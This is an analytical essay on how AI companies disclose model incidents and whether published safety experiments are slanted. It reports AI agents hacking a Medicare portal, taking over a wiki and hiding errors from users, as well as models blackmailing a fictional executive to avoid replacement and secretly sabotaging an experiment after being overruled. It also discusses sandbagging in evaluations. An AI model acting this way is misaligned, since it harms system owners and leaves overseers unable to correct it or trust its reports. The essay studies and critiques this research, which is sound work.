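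The public therefore learned of the breach after 97 days. For about the first 54 of them, OpenAI had apparently not found it. OpenAI then knew for at least 29 days before it told the agency, and the government took the other 14. (Some reports put the notice 84 days after the breach instead of 83. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*, for example, seems to combine the American date of the breach with the Australian date of the email.)

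OpenAI said it spent the time between discovery and notice "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. A company needs to check that a suspected breach is real, but it can warn the system's owner before it finishes investigating and say which facts are still uncertain. Keeping a weakness out of the news for a few weeks can protect the owner by denying information to attackers, but failing to tell the owner increases the risk, because the owner has to fix it. This is therefore a case where the company knew and delayed.

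Prime Minister Anthony Albanese also objected to how OpenAI delivered the news. OpenAI emailed a mailbox where members of the public report security flaws, and described the matter as a "security vulnerability". The email was fairly frank. It said that an OpenAI model had used the flaw to read internal files, and that OpenAI had found no evidence of access to personal information. But it looked like a routine tip-off and sat unread for almost 36 hours. OpenAI may have been careless without meaning to hide anything. Services Australia had not detected the breach, so if OpenAI had wanted to keep it secret, it could have sent nothing.

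The damage seems to have been small. In Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, OpenAI says the agent saw aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles calls the impact "relatively minor". The released messages show that government staff worried OpenAI might announce the breach before they were ready, so officials who complained about the company's delay also wanted some control over the timing.

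Anthropic's incidents are harder to classify. In July 2026 the company said its models had hacked into three organisations during testing, according to CBS News' *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior*. The Indian Express described the disclosure as coming "months after the fact". That delay alone doesn't show whether Anthropic discovered the intrusions late or knew about them and waited, which matters more than the length of the delay. If Anthropic found them in July, it reported them quickly.

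### Incidents that OpenAI chose not to disclose

In the spring of 2026, OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous ten years. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that researchers led by the Nightingale Collective found roughly 17,000 posts there and published their findings on 4 September. The next day, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not publicly disclosed the episode.

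The evidence that OpenAI chose not to disclose this is fairly strong. Reuters reported that OpenAI officials knew about the wiki and decided not to disclose it, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain*. OpenAI said it had kept quiet because the activity was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. It did not claim that it had only just found out.

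That explanation has some merit, because a company that reported every minor repeat of a known problem would bury the serious reports. But outsiders also want to know how often a problem occurs, and they can't find out if the company reports only the first example of each kind. Bok's publicity test would require OpenAI to defend the policy to the owners of the websites concerned, which would be awkward. OpenAI dropped the policy within two weeks.

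In an older case, a human hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023 and stole details about its technology from employees' discussions, The New York Times reported in July 2024. The hacker did not reach the systems where the company builds and stores its models. OpenAI's executives told the staff and the board in April 2023. They decided against telling the public or the police because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners, and because they believed he was a private individual without ties to a foreign government.

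In this case, the newspaper's sources said that executives knew about the break-in and decided not to disclose it, so it clearly belongs among the cases where a company chose not to tell. The executives may have been right that no customer needed a warning. But a few months later, OpenAI and other companies promised the White House that they would protect their models from theft. People deciding how much to rely on that promise would have wanted to know that someone had recently broken in, even if he took only conversations.

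Some other cases aren't on the list because they don't meet the same standard of evidence. OpenAI acknowledged an intrusion into RubyGems, a library of shared software, only after outsiders had reported it. That order of events doesn't show that OpenAI already knew about the intrusion, though the late acknowledgment looks bad next to the wiki.

| Incident | When it happened | When OpenAI found it | When it told those affected | When the public learned | Best-supported explanation |
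|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal | 19 June 2026 | By 12 August | 10 September | 24 September | Knew and delayed |
| Hugging Face | From about 10 July 2026 | 19–20 July | By 21 July | Intrusion on 16 July, OpenAI's part on 21 July | Did not know, despite warning signs in late May |
| German wiki | Spring 2026 | Before the outside report, according to Reuters | Unclear | 4 September | Chose not to tell |
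| Theft of internal discussions | Early 2023 | By April 2023 | Staff and board in April 2023 | July 2024 | Chose not to tell |

None of these cases shows a company saying something it knew to be false. The company and the newspaper give conflicting accounts of how OpenAI learned about Hugging Face, but that doesn't establish which one is mistaken, let alone that either is lying.

Some of the AI models gave a false picture of what they had done, which affects how much a company knows. Financiarul's *OpenAI raportează patru incidente cu agenți AI*, a Romanian report that draws on Fortune, describes a model that was supposed to look for public information but got into an organisation's internal system, downloaded 147,451 rows of non-public data and did not tell its evaluators. In another case, a model took hospital data from a government site after the site had blocked it. A second AI model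 checking the work did not consistently flag the unauthorised access. A company that relies on such checks can honestly publish a reassuring report that is wrong.

### OpenAI's disclosure policy

On 16 September 2026, eleven days after admitting its silence about the wiki, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which sets out rules for disclosing misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour that departs from a model's intended goals, instructions or safety limits. OpenAI published six reports at the same time. In one, a model wrote notes reminding itself to hide errors from users. In another, a model had to cite a web page for an answer it had calculated, so it put its own file online and cited that.

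OpenAI admitted that its earlier disclosures had been "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal", according to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*. The company had often waited to collect several examples into one report, or had added them to a new model's system card. This reason for delay is more mundane than a wish to deceive, and probably common.

Under the new rules, any employee can flag an incident. The safety and alignment teams then assess what happened, whether it affected anyone outside the company, and whether to publish it. Khaleej Times' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehaviour, vows transparency* (2026) notes that an incident does not need to have harmed anyone or been part of a pattern. This removes one of OpenAI's excuses for its silence about the wiki.

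According to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*, OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those needing minor investigation within twelve. Complex cases, including those where it may have to notify outsiders, have no fixed timetable. OpenAI said the attack on Hugging Face would have been one of these. The Medicare breach presumably would have been too, so Services Australia would not have been warned any sooner under the new deadlines. A separate deadline for notifying the owner of an affected system would have been more useful to the agency than any publication deadline.

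The company also still decides what to publish. Lian Jye Su, an industry analyst at Omdia, called the process "internal and voluntary" but a step in the right direction. An employee who thinks the company is hiding something can flag it under the rules but cannot make the company publish it.

By mid-October OpenAI's page listed 19 incidents, most from May or June. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, reported that OpenAI had taken months to discover or disclose the newest four, two of which it rated critical. All four dated from June, and OpenAI had found three only in August or September. One was a model's purchase on 26 June with someone else's cryptocurrency. The delays were therefore partly due to late detection, which a rule about prompt publication can't fix.

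OpenAI is also reportedly investigating tens of thousands of incidents. That total probably counts something different from the 19 published cases, so the gap between them doesn't show that the company has hidden nearly everything. A published case is an episode that people have investigated and written up, and it can contain many separate acts. One of the September reports covers 27 notes that a single model altered. If every post on the German wiki counted as an incident, that one episode would account for about 17,000.

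An incident under investigation may also turn out to be a false alarm. A monitor that wrongly flags one run in 100,000 would raise 10,000 false alarms in a billion runs, even if no model had misbehaved. To make the totals comparable, OpenAI would have to say what it counts as one incident and how many of the incidents it has finished investigating were real. The published cases can't substitute for this information, because OpenAI says they are neither a full account nor a guide to how often misalignment occurs.

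### Did anyone appeal to the public good?

OpenAI gave ordinary reasons for its delays and silences. It was checking the facts about Medicare, it thought the wiki was not a security incident, and in 2023 its executives thought the theft had not affected customers. In each case OpenAI claimed that it wasn't ready to tell people or had no need to, not that people would be better off not knowing.

This is weak evidence that AI companies hold back bad news more out of habit and convenience than out of a belief that secrecy will help save the world. An executive who hid an accident because he feared that the public would panic, or that a less careful rival would benefit, would be unlikely to say so. The stated reasons also suit the company, which would rather not publicise its failures whatever it thinks about the public good.

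In one case, two companies did explicitly appeal to the public good when they announced that they were keeping something back. On 5 December 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic issued a joint statement about cryptography, the mathematics that keeps online communication secure. While testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the methods that now protect the internet. They said the weaknesses did not affect the newer American standards designed to resist quantum computers and were not an immediate threat to the public. They supported the US government's call to move to those standards faster, and said they would finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027.

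The companies did not name the affected methods. They said they would not publish how or exactly when they had found the weaknesses, and that they had consulted the government closely about what to disclose and when. They argued that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act. Publishing an attack before people have replaced the vulnerable systems would take that time away.

This is declared withholding, and it should pass Bok's test. Most people whose messages and bank accounts depend on the old methods would presumably agree that attackers should not get instructions. They also learn from the announcement that they should switch, which is what they most need to know. By contrast, the silence about the wiki gave nobody outside OpenAI a reason to ask questions.

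The public also had information from outside the two companies. The Record reported that Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the US had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned methods in current use. The agency also saw no immediate threat. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) mentions a New York Times report that the US National Security Agency had asked both companies to suspend their research on cryptography. If that is right, the American government also took the findings seriously, and the companies disagreed with it about part of the problem, since they said in their statement that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

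Outsiders still have to trust the statement's claim that the companies reported the weaknesses "promptly", because they can't check it without dates that the companies are withholding. The companies may have a good reason to withhold them, since the dates could help an adversary judge how quickly a model can find such flaws. But the dates would also show how long each company waited before telling the government. Someone with access to the internal records could check the dates and report only whether "promptly" was fair.

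Disclosing that a secret exists also has a downside. The price of Bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell sharply as people guessed at what the companies had found. According to the Financial Times, the findings do not break RSA-2048, a standard common in online finance. Falsely saying that all was well would have kept people calmer for a while, but it would have given banks and governments less reason to hurry.

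### What has followed, and what may still be hidden

Australia set up a taskforce to examine the Medicare breach and consider whether anyone had committed a crime. The incident has strengthened the government's case for an AI safety law in 2027. OpenAI paused some of its training after the attack on Hugging Face. Its largest planned run of one kind was still on hold in late August.

On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the European Commission plans to open formal investigations of both Anthropic and OpenAI, perhaps before the end of the month. The Commission had reportedly already asked the companies how they contain and test their models. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers think an exemption for research in the EU's AI law may cover the tests. The US Federal Trade Commission has also begun an inquiry.

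These inquiries may encourage companies to be more careful, but they could also discourage them from looking for incidents. Australia learned about the Medicare breach because OpenAI searched its old records and belatedly sent an email. A company that never searched would have had nothing to report and would have avoided the prime minister's criticism. If regulators punish companies more for admitting an incident than for failing to look for one, they will hear about fewer incidents. They can reduce this problem by penalising late notice and poor monitoring, and by giving companies credit for prompt reports.

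Both of OpenAI's known decisions to stay silent eventually came out, but successful concealment stays hidden, as Walker said of noble lies. If AI companies had made 200 similar decisions and 198 were still secret, the public record would look the same. So these cases don't show how likely exposure is, which a consequentialist would need to know to judge whether concealment does more good than harm.

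The exposed cases suggest that secrets are harder to keep when many people could know them or when they leave public traces. Every employee at OpenAI could have known about the 2023 theft, and the story took about 15 months to reach a newspaper. The agents on the German wiki left thousands of posts on a public website, and researchers could rebuild deleted pages from its edit history. The Medicare breach left traces mainly in the records of OpenAI and an agency that had not noticed it. A company would have a better chance of hiding an incident like that than the exposed cases suggest.

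Comparing two separate searches sometimes makes it possible to estimate how many incidents nobody has found. Suppose a company's own review finds 40 incidents and outside researchers find 10, with 5 on both lists. The outsiders found 5 of the company's 40, or one in eight. If they also found one in eight of all incidents, the total is about 80. The two lists together contain 45 different incidents, so about 35 would remain undiscovered. The true number is probably higher, because both searches tend to find the most obvious incidents. The method also requires the company to show someone its full internal list, including the incidents it has decided not to publish.

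## Whether published AI safety experiments are slanted

AI companies also decide which of their safety experiments to publish and how to describe them. They have more freedom with experiments than with accidents, because researchers design the experiments and can design another if the result is uninteresting. Some critics think companies and researchers exaggerate the danger to win attention, funding or regulation, while others think companies understate it to sell their products.

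### Who makes each charge

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's "AI czar", made the best-known charge of exaggeration in October 2025. He wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", according to Pietsch (2025), in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. Sacks thinks Anthropic uses fear of AI to persuade the government to act, according to Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026). This differs a little from the usual meaning of regulatory capture, which is that an industry controls the agency that is supposed to regulate it. The usual worry is that a rich company can afford to obey rules that would ruin its smaller rivals. Jack Clark, the Anthropic co-founder whose post Sacks was answering, called the attack "perplexing", according to The Decoder's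 *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*, and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas.

Sacks repeated the charge in September 2026, after the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for slower development. Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026) reprints a post in which he told them to slow down on their own if their unreleased models were so frightening. He also denied that METR, which evaluates AI models, was independent, calling it "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff". In CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026), he said that fear of AI was "becoming a panic".

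Most of this is evidence about motive. Anthropic does want regulation, and research on dangerous models helps it make the case. But a company that had found a real danger would ask for regulation too. Sacks also conceded in his September post that he does not see what the companies see in their laboratories. He pointed out that they could owe enormous damages if their products enabled a serious cyberattack. Fear of such lawsuits would give a company a reason to play the danger down.

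The accusation that AI companies understate the dangers of their models comes mainly from AI safety researchers who have read the companies' reports closely. They can also point to a motive, such as the pressure Karnofsky felt under Anthropic's old policy to find that its models lacked dangerous abilities. Anthropic therefore has reasons both to exaggerate the dangers of AI in general and to understate those of the model it is about to sell. A reader can't correct for both by assuming that everything it publishes is slanted in the same direction.

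### Anthropic's blackmail experiment

Sacks has also attacked Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment*, a study published in June 2025. In its main scenario, a model plays "Alex", an AI that reads and sends email for a fictional company and has standing instructions to serve American interests. Alex learns from the emails that the company is adopting a more global strategy, and that an executive called Kyle Johnson will replace it that afternoon with a model that shares the new aims. It also learns that Johnson is having an affair. The study tested whether the model would threaten to expose him.

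They ran this scenario 100 times on each of 16 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and other developers. Another Claude model classified the results, with some help from fixed text searches. In a second version, the researchers gave the model no goal and told it that its replacement had the same aims as the company. They also wrote a scenario about a military contractor. In it, a rival firm that shares the model's goal asks the model for secret blueprints, and nobody threatens to replace the model. These are the results for seven of the models.

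| Model | Blackmail, with replacement and conflicting goals | Blackmail, with replacement only | Leaking blueprints, with conflicting goals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 78% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 0% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% | 73% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65% | 1% | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | 0% | 6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 0% | 44% |

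When the researchers removed both the threat and the conflict, no model blackmailed anyone, and the only leak was by Llama 4 Maverick. Giving Claude Opus 4 three rules, including one against using personal affairs as leverage, cut its blackmail rate from 96 to 37 per cent.

In a more extreme scenario, Johnson was trapped in a server room with dangerously little oxygen, and the model could cancel the alert to the emergency services. Seven of the ten models in the published results cancelled it more than half the time. Anthropic had left out models that cancelled more than 1 per cent of alerts even when they had no conflict with Johnson. The exclusion was sensible, because those models had probably misunderstood the situation.

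Anthropic was open about how artificial the scenario was. The emails implied that colleagues had already failed to change Johnson's mind, that nobody could reach the chief executive, and that Johnson's likely successors agreed with him. The researchers had repeatedly rewritten the prompts to make two Claude models misbehave more often. They warned that real workplaces offer better options, and that mentioning the affair so close to the shutdown might have encouraged the model to use it. They also said they knew of no such case outside a test. Aengus Lynch, the lead author, wrote in a statement reprinted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Tales of Agentic Misalignment* that it had taken "hundreds of prompts" to trigger blackmail in Claude.

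Anthropic's report accurately describes a contrived test. Anthropic would have misreported the test if it had hidden an instruction to commit blackmail, or had run the scenario 500 times and published only the worst 100 runs.

The presentation was less careful than the disclosures. The chart near the top of the post shows five models with blackmail rates of 79 per cent or more, averaging 86 per cent. The full chart, much further down, shows all 16 models, which average 62 per cent and include four at 15 per cent or less. The first chart's caption refers readers to the full chart, but someone who looked only at the first would get a false impression. Anthropic also wrote that models "consistently chose harm over failure", which is hard to reconcile with the four low rates.

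In Fox Business' *Expert rips ‘irresponsible’ AI study over blackmail scenarios*, Sacks says that the researchers revised the prompt more than 200 times to get a headline, and that blackmail was the only logical result. He is right that they worked hard to provoke it and closed off the alternatives. But he is wrong that the model was following a form of instruction, because nobody had instructed it to blackmail. Claude Opus 4 did so in 86 of 100 runs even without an assigned goal, when it could have accepted its replacement. Looking for failures this way is legitimate and, as with a car crash test, doesn't imply that they are common in ordinary use.

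Sacks added that, a year later, nobody had seen the behaviour outside a test. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, a follow-up by Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), describes the closest real case, which involved coercion but not blackmail. An AI agent published a personal attack on the maintainer of a software library to make him reverse his decision to reject its code.

### What the public heard

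The blackmail result first appeared in May 2025 in the system card for Claude Opus 4, the document published with the model to describe its tests and their results. The headline of Nolan (2025), *Anthropic's new AI model threatened to reveal engineer's affair*, doesn't mention that the engineer was fictional, though the summary directly below it does. Live Science's *Threaten an AI chatbot and it will lie, cheat* presents a result that ranged from 0 to 96 per cent across models as a prediction about any chatbot.

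Other coverage was better. Fortune (2025) quoted the researchers' warning that they had forced the models to choose between failure and harm. Goldman (2025), in *When an AI model misbehaves, the public deserves to know*, argued that people also need to understand what such a result means.

The story kept changing as people retold it. Betsy Atkins, who chairs a Google Cloud advisory board, told Fox Business that every model had "burrowed into systems they were not authorized to get access to". In fact, the researchers had given the models full access to the company's email. Atkins may have misremembered, but viewers would have thought that every model had hacked its employer. Anthropic is responsible for its top chart and its wording, but it can hardly be blamed for her misstatement.

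### Attempts to repeat it

The writer nostalgebraist called the study "deeply, offensively unserious work" and then tested its scenario. They rewrote it so that an ordinary company was switching one of its products from Claude to an OpenAI model, and made the employees more professional. To their surprise, Claude Opus 4 still often schemed to avoid replacement. It blackmailed someone in only 1 of 30 runs, but it often told other employees about the affair or invented technical objections to the switch. It accepted the change in about half the runs.

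Nostalgebraist then deleted a line telling the model to consider what its situation implied for its "ability to continue pursuing your goals". The scheming disappeared in ten runs of one rewritten version. Lynch said the behaviour persisted in his own tests without the line, and nostalgebraist still got blackmail after deleting it from the original scenario. The behaviour was therefore real, but a small change in wording could greatly alter how often it occurred.

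*Narration-of-Thought* (2026) reports that newer models behaved differently in a rerun of the blackmail and espionage scenarios. In the espionage scenario, every model clearly refused to leak the files. In the blackmail scenario, the models either refused or ran out of space while apparently refusing. Developers have had a year to train their models against the published scenarios, so the rerun doesn't show that the original result was wrong. The paper concludes that a real test would need harder, less widely known scenarios.

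Anthropic has since given an explanation for part of the problem. Nearly all of the Claude 4 models' training against harmful behaviour used chats in which the model had no tools. Adding descriptions of tools to this training substantially reduced the misbehaviour, even when the tools were of no use for the task. This suggests that the safety training had not carried over well from conversation to office work with tools. This explanation is less dramatic than a model trying to preserve itself, but the failure still matters to anyone who gives a model an email account.

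Lynch and colleagues created new scenarios for their 2026 study. In one, a model objects to an experiment at an AI company, and the project leader overrules it. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the experiment in 11 of 20 runs. Kimi K2.6 took a covert step once, and the other ten models took none in 200 runs combined. The researchers disclosed that they had looked for failures, had developed this scenario mainly against two of the models, and had too few runs to rank the models. A model with no sabotage in 20 runs could still sabotage the experiment about 16 per cent of the time. Because Lynch and Anthropic were involved again, the study is better evidence that reporting has improved than that outsiders would get the same results.

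### The comparison with talking apes

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) makes a more careful case than Sacks did. Its twelve authors work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and want better research because they take the risks seriously. The paper compares studies of "scheming", which means covertly and strategically pursuing goals that people did not intend, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes.

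Allen and Beatrix Gardner raised a chimpanzee called Washoe like a child and taught her 132 signs. She became famous for signing "water bird" when she first saw a swan. Researchers at the time recorded feats like this without asking how often an ape would produce one by chance. Herb Terrace, who had hoped that his chimpanzee Nim would one day interpret for wild apes, recorded every session and counted the signs. He found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting Nim, and that Nim's longest "sentence" was a repeated request for an orange. Funding for ape language research disappeared after he published these findings.

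Summerfield and colleagues think research on scheming also relies too much on anecdotes. People often repeat a story from GPT-4's system card, in which the model hired a worker through the website TaskRabbit and pretended to be blind so that he would solve a test meant to keep out bots. They seldom mention that a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and operated the browser. The prompts aren't public, so outsiders can't tell how much more help the model had.

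Many of the studies also lack a useful comparison. In one, models answered dangerous questions wrongly after researchers told them to, which may show only that models follow instructions. Summerfield and colleagues suggest retelling the frightening scenarios as harmless ones. A model ordered both to finish its work and to shut down may waver between the two. It might waver in the same way, without anyone considering it a threat to humanity, if it were told to recommend one dessert and then informed that another was better.

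They also object to describing models as if they had human minds. One paper uses forms of "pretend" 137 times, although it isn't clear what pretending means for a system that can play any character. Playing a gangster convincingly doesn't show that an actor wants to commit crimes. Much of the work also comes from a small, overlapping group of authors who expect extremely powerful AI soon. Sincere concern can lead them to overinterpret what they see, much as the ape researchers did with animals they had raised.

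Some of these criticisms apply to the blackmail study. Anthropic ran each scenario 100 times and included versions without a threat or a conflict, so it did not rely on anecdotes alone. But those comparisons don't show how often a model would blackmail Johnson if it could write to the chief executive instead. The objection to mental language applies more fully. Lynch wrote that the models "knew what they were doing", and his evidence was the reasoning they wrote out before acting. Anthropic warned in the same study that such reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer.

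Defenders of the research reply that its purpose is to show what can happen. *Contrived evaluations are useful evaluations* argues that a test can reveal a capability even if the researchers needed hundreds of prompts to bring it out. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic defended the blackmail study as proof that such failures exist, since the company trains its models not to blackmail people even in silly scenarios. One clear case is enough to show that a failure can happen, but not that AI models tend to blackmail people.

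Summerfield and colleagues anticipated several other replies. They grant that AI models, unlike chimpanzees, are rapidly improving, and that a study that waits for every possible control could be useless by the time it appears. They reject the argument that scheming would be so catastrophic that people should accept weaker evidence for it. If researchers let the stakes affect how they read the evidence, they may mislead one another and damage the field's credibility. This is right, but people can still take precautions against scheming without claiming that it is likely, just as homeowners buy fire insurance without expecting a fire.

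The comparison with apes has also become less apt in one respect. Apes never began talking outside the laboratory, whereas OpenAI's agent broke into Australia's Medicare portal. The break-in doesn't prove that the agent was scheming, but it shows that AI misbehaviour isn't confined to scenarios that researchers write to provoke it.

### Reading a rate of 96 per cent

The figure of 96 per cent for Claude Opus 4 can mislead, mainly because the researchers tried hundreds of prompts before they settled on the one that produced it. Chance makes little difference, since they ran that prompt 100 times, and its true rate is probably between 90 and 98 per cent.

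Trying many prompts can produce an alarming rate by luck. Suppose a model would blackmail someone in 10 per cent of runs whatever the wording, and researchers try 200 wordings ten times each. The worst result will probably be 40 per cent or more. But luck can't explain a rate of 96 runs in 100, and the same prompt also worked on other companies' models, which the researchers had not tuned it for.

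Experimental design can explain much of the apparent slant. If the first 199 drafts of a scenario had produced blackmail 5 per cent of the time and the last one 96 per cent, the average would be 5.5 per cent. That average wouldn't predict how Claude behaves in a real office, because the researchers invented all 200 situations. But the results of the discarded drafts would show how hard it was to create a situation in which Claude usually resorted to blackmail.

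The researchers developed the scenario while looking for failures in Claude Sonnet 3.6 and Claude Opus 4, so it isn't fair to compare Claude Opus 4's 96 per cent blackmail rate with GPT-4o's 15 per cent. If they had spent as long refining a scenario against GPT-4o, the order might have been reversed, as Anthropic more or less acknowledged. The 96 per cent figure shows only that Claude Opus 4 nearly always resorted to blackmail in a situation carefully built to provoke it.

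### Whether system cards support their reassurances

The same questions apply to reassuring results. Testers who don't try hard to bring out a model's abilities will report low failure rates, just as researchers who search hard for failures will report high ones.

AI Lab Watch, a website that reviews AI companies' safety work, examined reports by OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in its 2025 review, *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*. It found that the companies usually didn't explain why their results implied that their models were not too dangerous, especially for biological weapons and hacking. It also found that the companies underestimated what their models could do, and published too little for outsiders to judge by how much.

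A companion post, *New website analyzing AI companies' model evals*, gives examples. OpenAI reported that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, meaning they had not yet crossed its high-risk threshold. It cited four tests of knowledge and troubleshooting. Its o3 model did well on one and matched or substantially beat human experts on the other three. OpenAI did not say what score would have changed its conclusion. Anthropic said that Claude 3.7 Sonnet couldn't do software tasks that take a person two to eight hours, but on at least one test the company seemed not to have drawn out the model's full ability.

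These tests may also have been too easy to be conclusive. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that models were approaching perfect scores on most public multiple-choice tests of dangerous biology, and that one of these tests resembled a science quiz. A perfect score on such a quiz doesn't show that a model can help someone make a weapon or that it is safe.

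*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) measured what companies disclose, using a checklist of 23 items that a report on chemical and biological tests should contain. OpenAI's report on o3 at least partly covered 11 of the 20 items that applied to one test and 8 of 22 for another. For their best-reported tests, the Claude Opus 4 report covered 11 of 23 items and the Gemini 2.5 Pro report covered 5 of 19. Companies may have left out some information to keep dangerous details secret, but at least one company had provided at least part of the information for 16 of the 23 items, so companies could evidently disclose more than they do.

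Mahule, in *From Claims to Compliance*, rated 412 claims from a wider range of documents: 68 model descriptions on Hugging Face and 24 reports from HELM, a standard set of tests. About 38 per cent of the claims had good support and 20 per cent had none. Safety claims had the weakest support, with 26 per cent well supported and 28 per cent unsupported. The sample isn't made up of the leading companies' system cards, so the results show a common weakness in AI documentation rather than anything specific to those companies.

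More recent criticism concerns a different kind of test, of whether a model has harmful aims and could hide its abilities. Redwood Research argues that these tests are less reliable than system cards and risk reports make them appear, because models can often tell that they are being tested, testers may not have brought out the models' full abilities, and a model might underperform on purpose. Redwood notes that METR broadly agrees with the companies that such tests are reliable, though with more uncertainty. If METR's ties to Anthropic did affect its judgement, as Sacks complains, they might have made it too reassuring rather than too alarmist.

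Sacks's complaint also points to a real gap in reporting. *Audit Cards* (2025) found that most reports on AI tests leave out the testers' backgrounds, their conflicts of interest and how much access they had to the model. If METR and other testers always published this information, readers could check for such ties.

### Selection, poor design and deception

None of these critics has shown that anyone deliberately misreported a result. The researchers who ran the blackmail study selected a scenario that produced blackmail, but they said so and released their code. The system cards often contain conclusions that their evidence doesn't support, but such conclusions can still be sincere, and even true. The retellings of the TaskRabbit story left out important facts, but the people who ran the test reported those facts themselves.

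Misleading presentation is harder to rule out than inaccurate reporting. A company can publish only accurate figures and still mislead readers by choosing the five most alarming models for the first chart, or the easiest tests for the safety section. As with undisclosed incidents, whether this is deception depends on what people at the company intended.

Internal records could settle whether published experiments are slanted. If a company's biologists told its executives that a model had a 40 per cent chance of being able to help a novice make a weapon, and the company called this unlikely in the system card without mentioning the estimate, that would be strong evidence of deliberate understatement. A written request that researchers drop a scenario because the model behaved too well in it would be similar evidence of exaggeration. Even without such messages, a full log of the scenarios and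 tests a company tried would help, as would announcing the tests in advance and letting outsiders repeat them.

*Contrived evaluations are useful evaluations* suggests also measuring how long it takes people to get a model to misbehave. Anthropic has already paid outsiders to try to extract dangerous information from its models, and it could also pay them to try to elicit blackmail. The study would deserve its headlines if most people succeeded within ten minutes, but Sacks's complaint would look stronger if skilled testers needed a hundred hours.

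Outsiders can check for exaggeration more easily than for understatement. Anyone with access to a released model can rerun a frightening scenario, as nostalgebraist did within a few days. But when a company says that a new model failed to do something dangerous, only the company knows how hard its testers tried.

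## What deceiving research subjects does to later trust

The blackmail study deceived the AI models it tested by presenting an invented situation as real. Psychologists have long deceived human subjects to get useful results. They do so under written rules, and several researchers have measured whether people who have been deceived trust the next researcher less. Arguments about lying for the greater good rarely include such evidence. The stakes in the psychology experiments are small, so they are better evidence of how suspicion spreads than of whether preventing a catastrophe could justify a lie.

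### The psychologists' rules and the economists' ban

The American Psychological Association's *Ethical Principles of Psychologists and Code of Conduct* (2017) allows deception in research only if the psychologist expects the study to have significant scientific, educational or applied value and has concluded that no honest method would work. Psychologists may not deceive people about research likely to cause physical pain or severe emotional distress. They must also explain the deception as early as they can, preferably as soon as a person has taken part and at the latest when they finish collecting data, and must let people withdraw their data.

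These rules are public, so they do better on Bok's publicity test than a policy of secret lying would. In practice, though, they may be applied loosely. Rahwan, Fasolo and Hauser (2022), in *Deception about study purpose does not affect participant behavior*, point out that psychologists use deception too often to be reserving it for especially important studies. They also cite evidence that researchers studying honesty and helpfulness commonly have honest methods available but don't use them.

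Experimental economists generally forbid deception, and their main journal won't consider papers that use it. Some think deception is immoral, but Charness, Samek and van de Ven (2021), in *What is considered deception in experimental economics?*, explain that the norm rests mostly on a practical worry. Suppose a researcher gives you $10 and asks whether you want to share it with a stranger in another room. If an earlier researcher lied to you, you may suspect there is no stranger. You then keep the money, and the researcher wrongly concludes you are selfish.

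A researcher who deceives subjects gets a publishable result, but much of the harm falls on colleagues who later use the same subjects. The deception resembles Sidgwick's lie, which does good only because most people are honest. Gneezy recalls in *Experimental methods* (2026) that Tim Cason, a former editor of that journal, used to joke that he might publish a paper using deception but would then reject every later paper from the same laboratory.

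The ban is firmer on false statements than on silence or vague wording. Charness and colleagues surveyed economists about seven doubtful techniques, such as letting subjects misread the word "random". For several of them, about half the economists thought the technique mostly appropriate if there was no other good way to answer the question. Of the students surveyed who had taken part in experiments, 73 per cent didn't know their laboratory banned deception. A ban that subjects haven't heard of can spare them bad experiences, but it gives them no other reason to trust the researcher.

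### An experiment on being deceived

Jamison, Karlan and Schechter (2008), in *To deceive or not to deceive*, tested the economists' worry by deceiving some of their subjects. They recruited 261 people, mostly students, at the University of California, Berkeley, to play a game in pairs. One player had $20 and could send any part of it to the other. The researchers tripled whatever the player sent, and the partner then decided how much to return. All the players thought they had a human partner, but 129 of them were playing against a computer programmed to imitate earlier human players. The researchers told these 129 the truth while they waited for their money.

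Two to three weeks later, everyone was invited to what looked like an unrelated experiment run by someone else. Of the people who had been deceived, 51 per cent came back, compared with 58 per cent of the others. The gap could easily be chance. By the usual statistical standard, the results are consistent with deception doing anything from lowering the return rate by about 19 percentage points to raising it by about 5, so the experiment neither confirms nor rules out the economists' worry.

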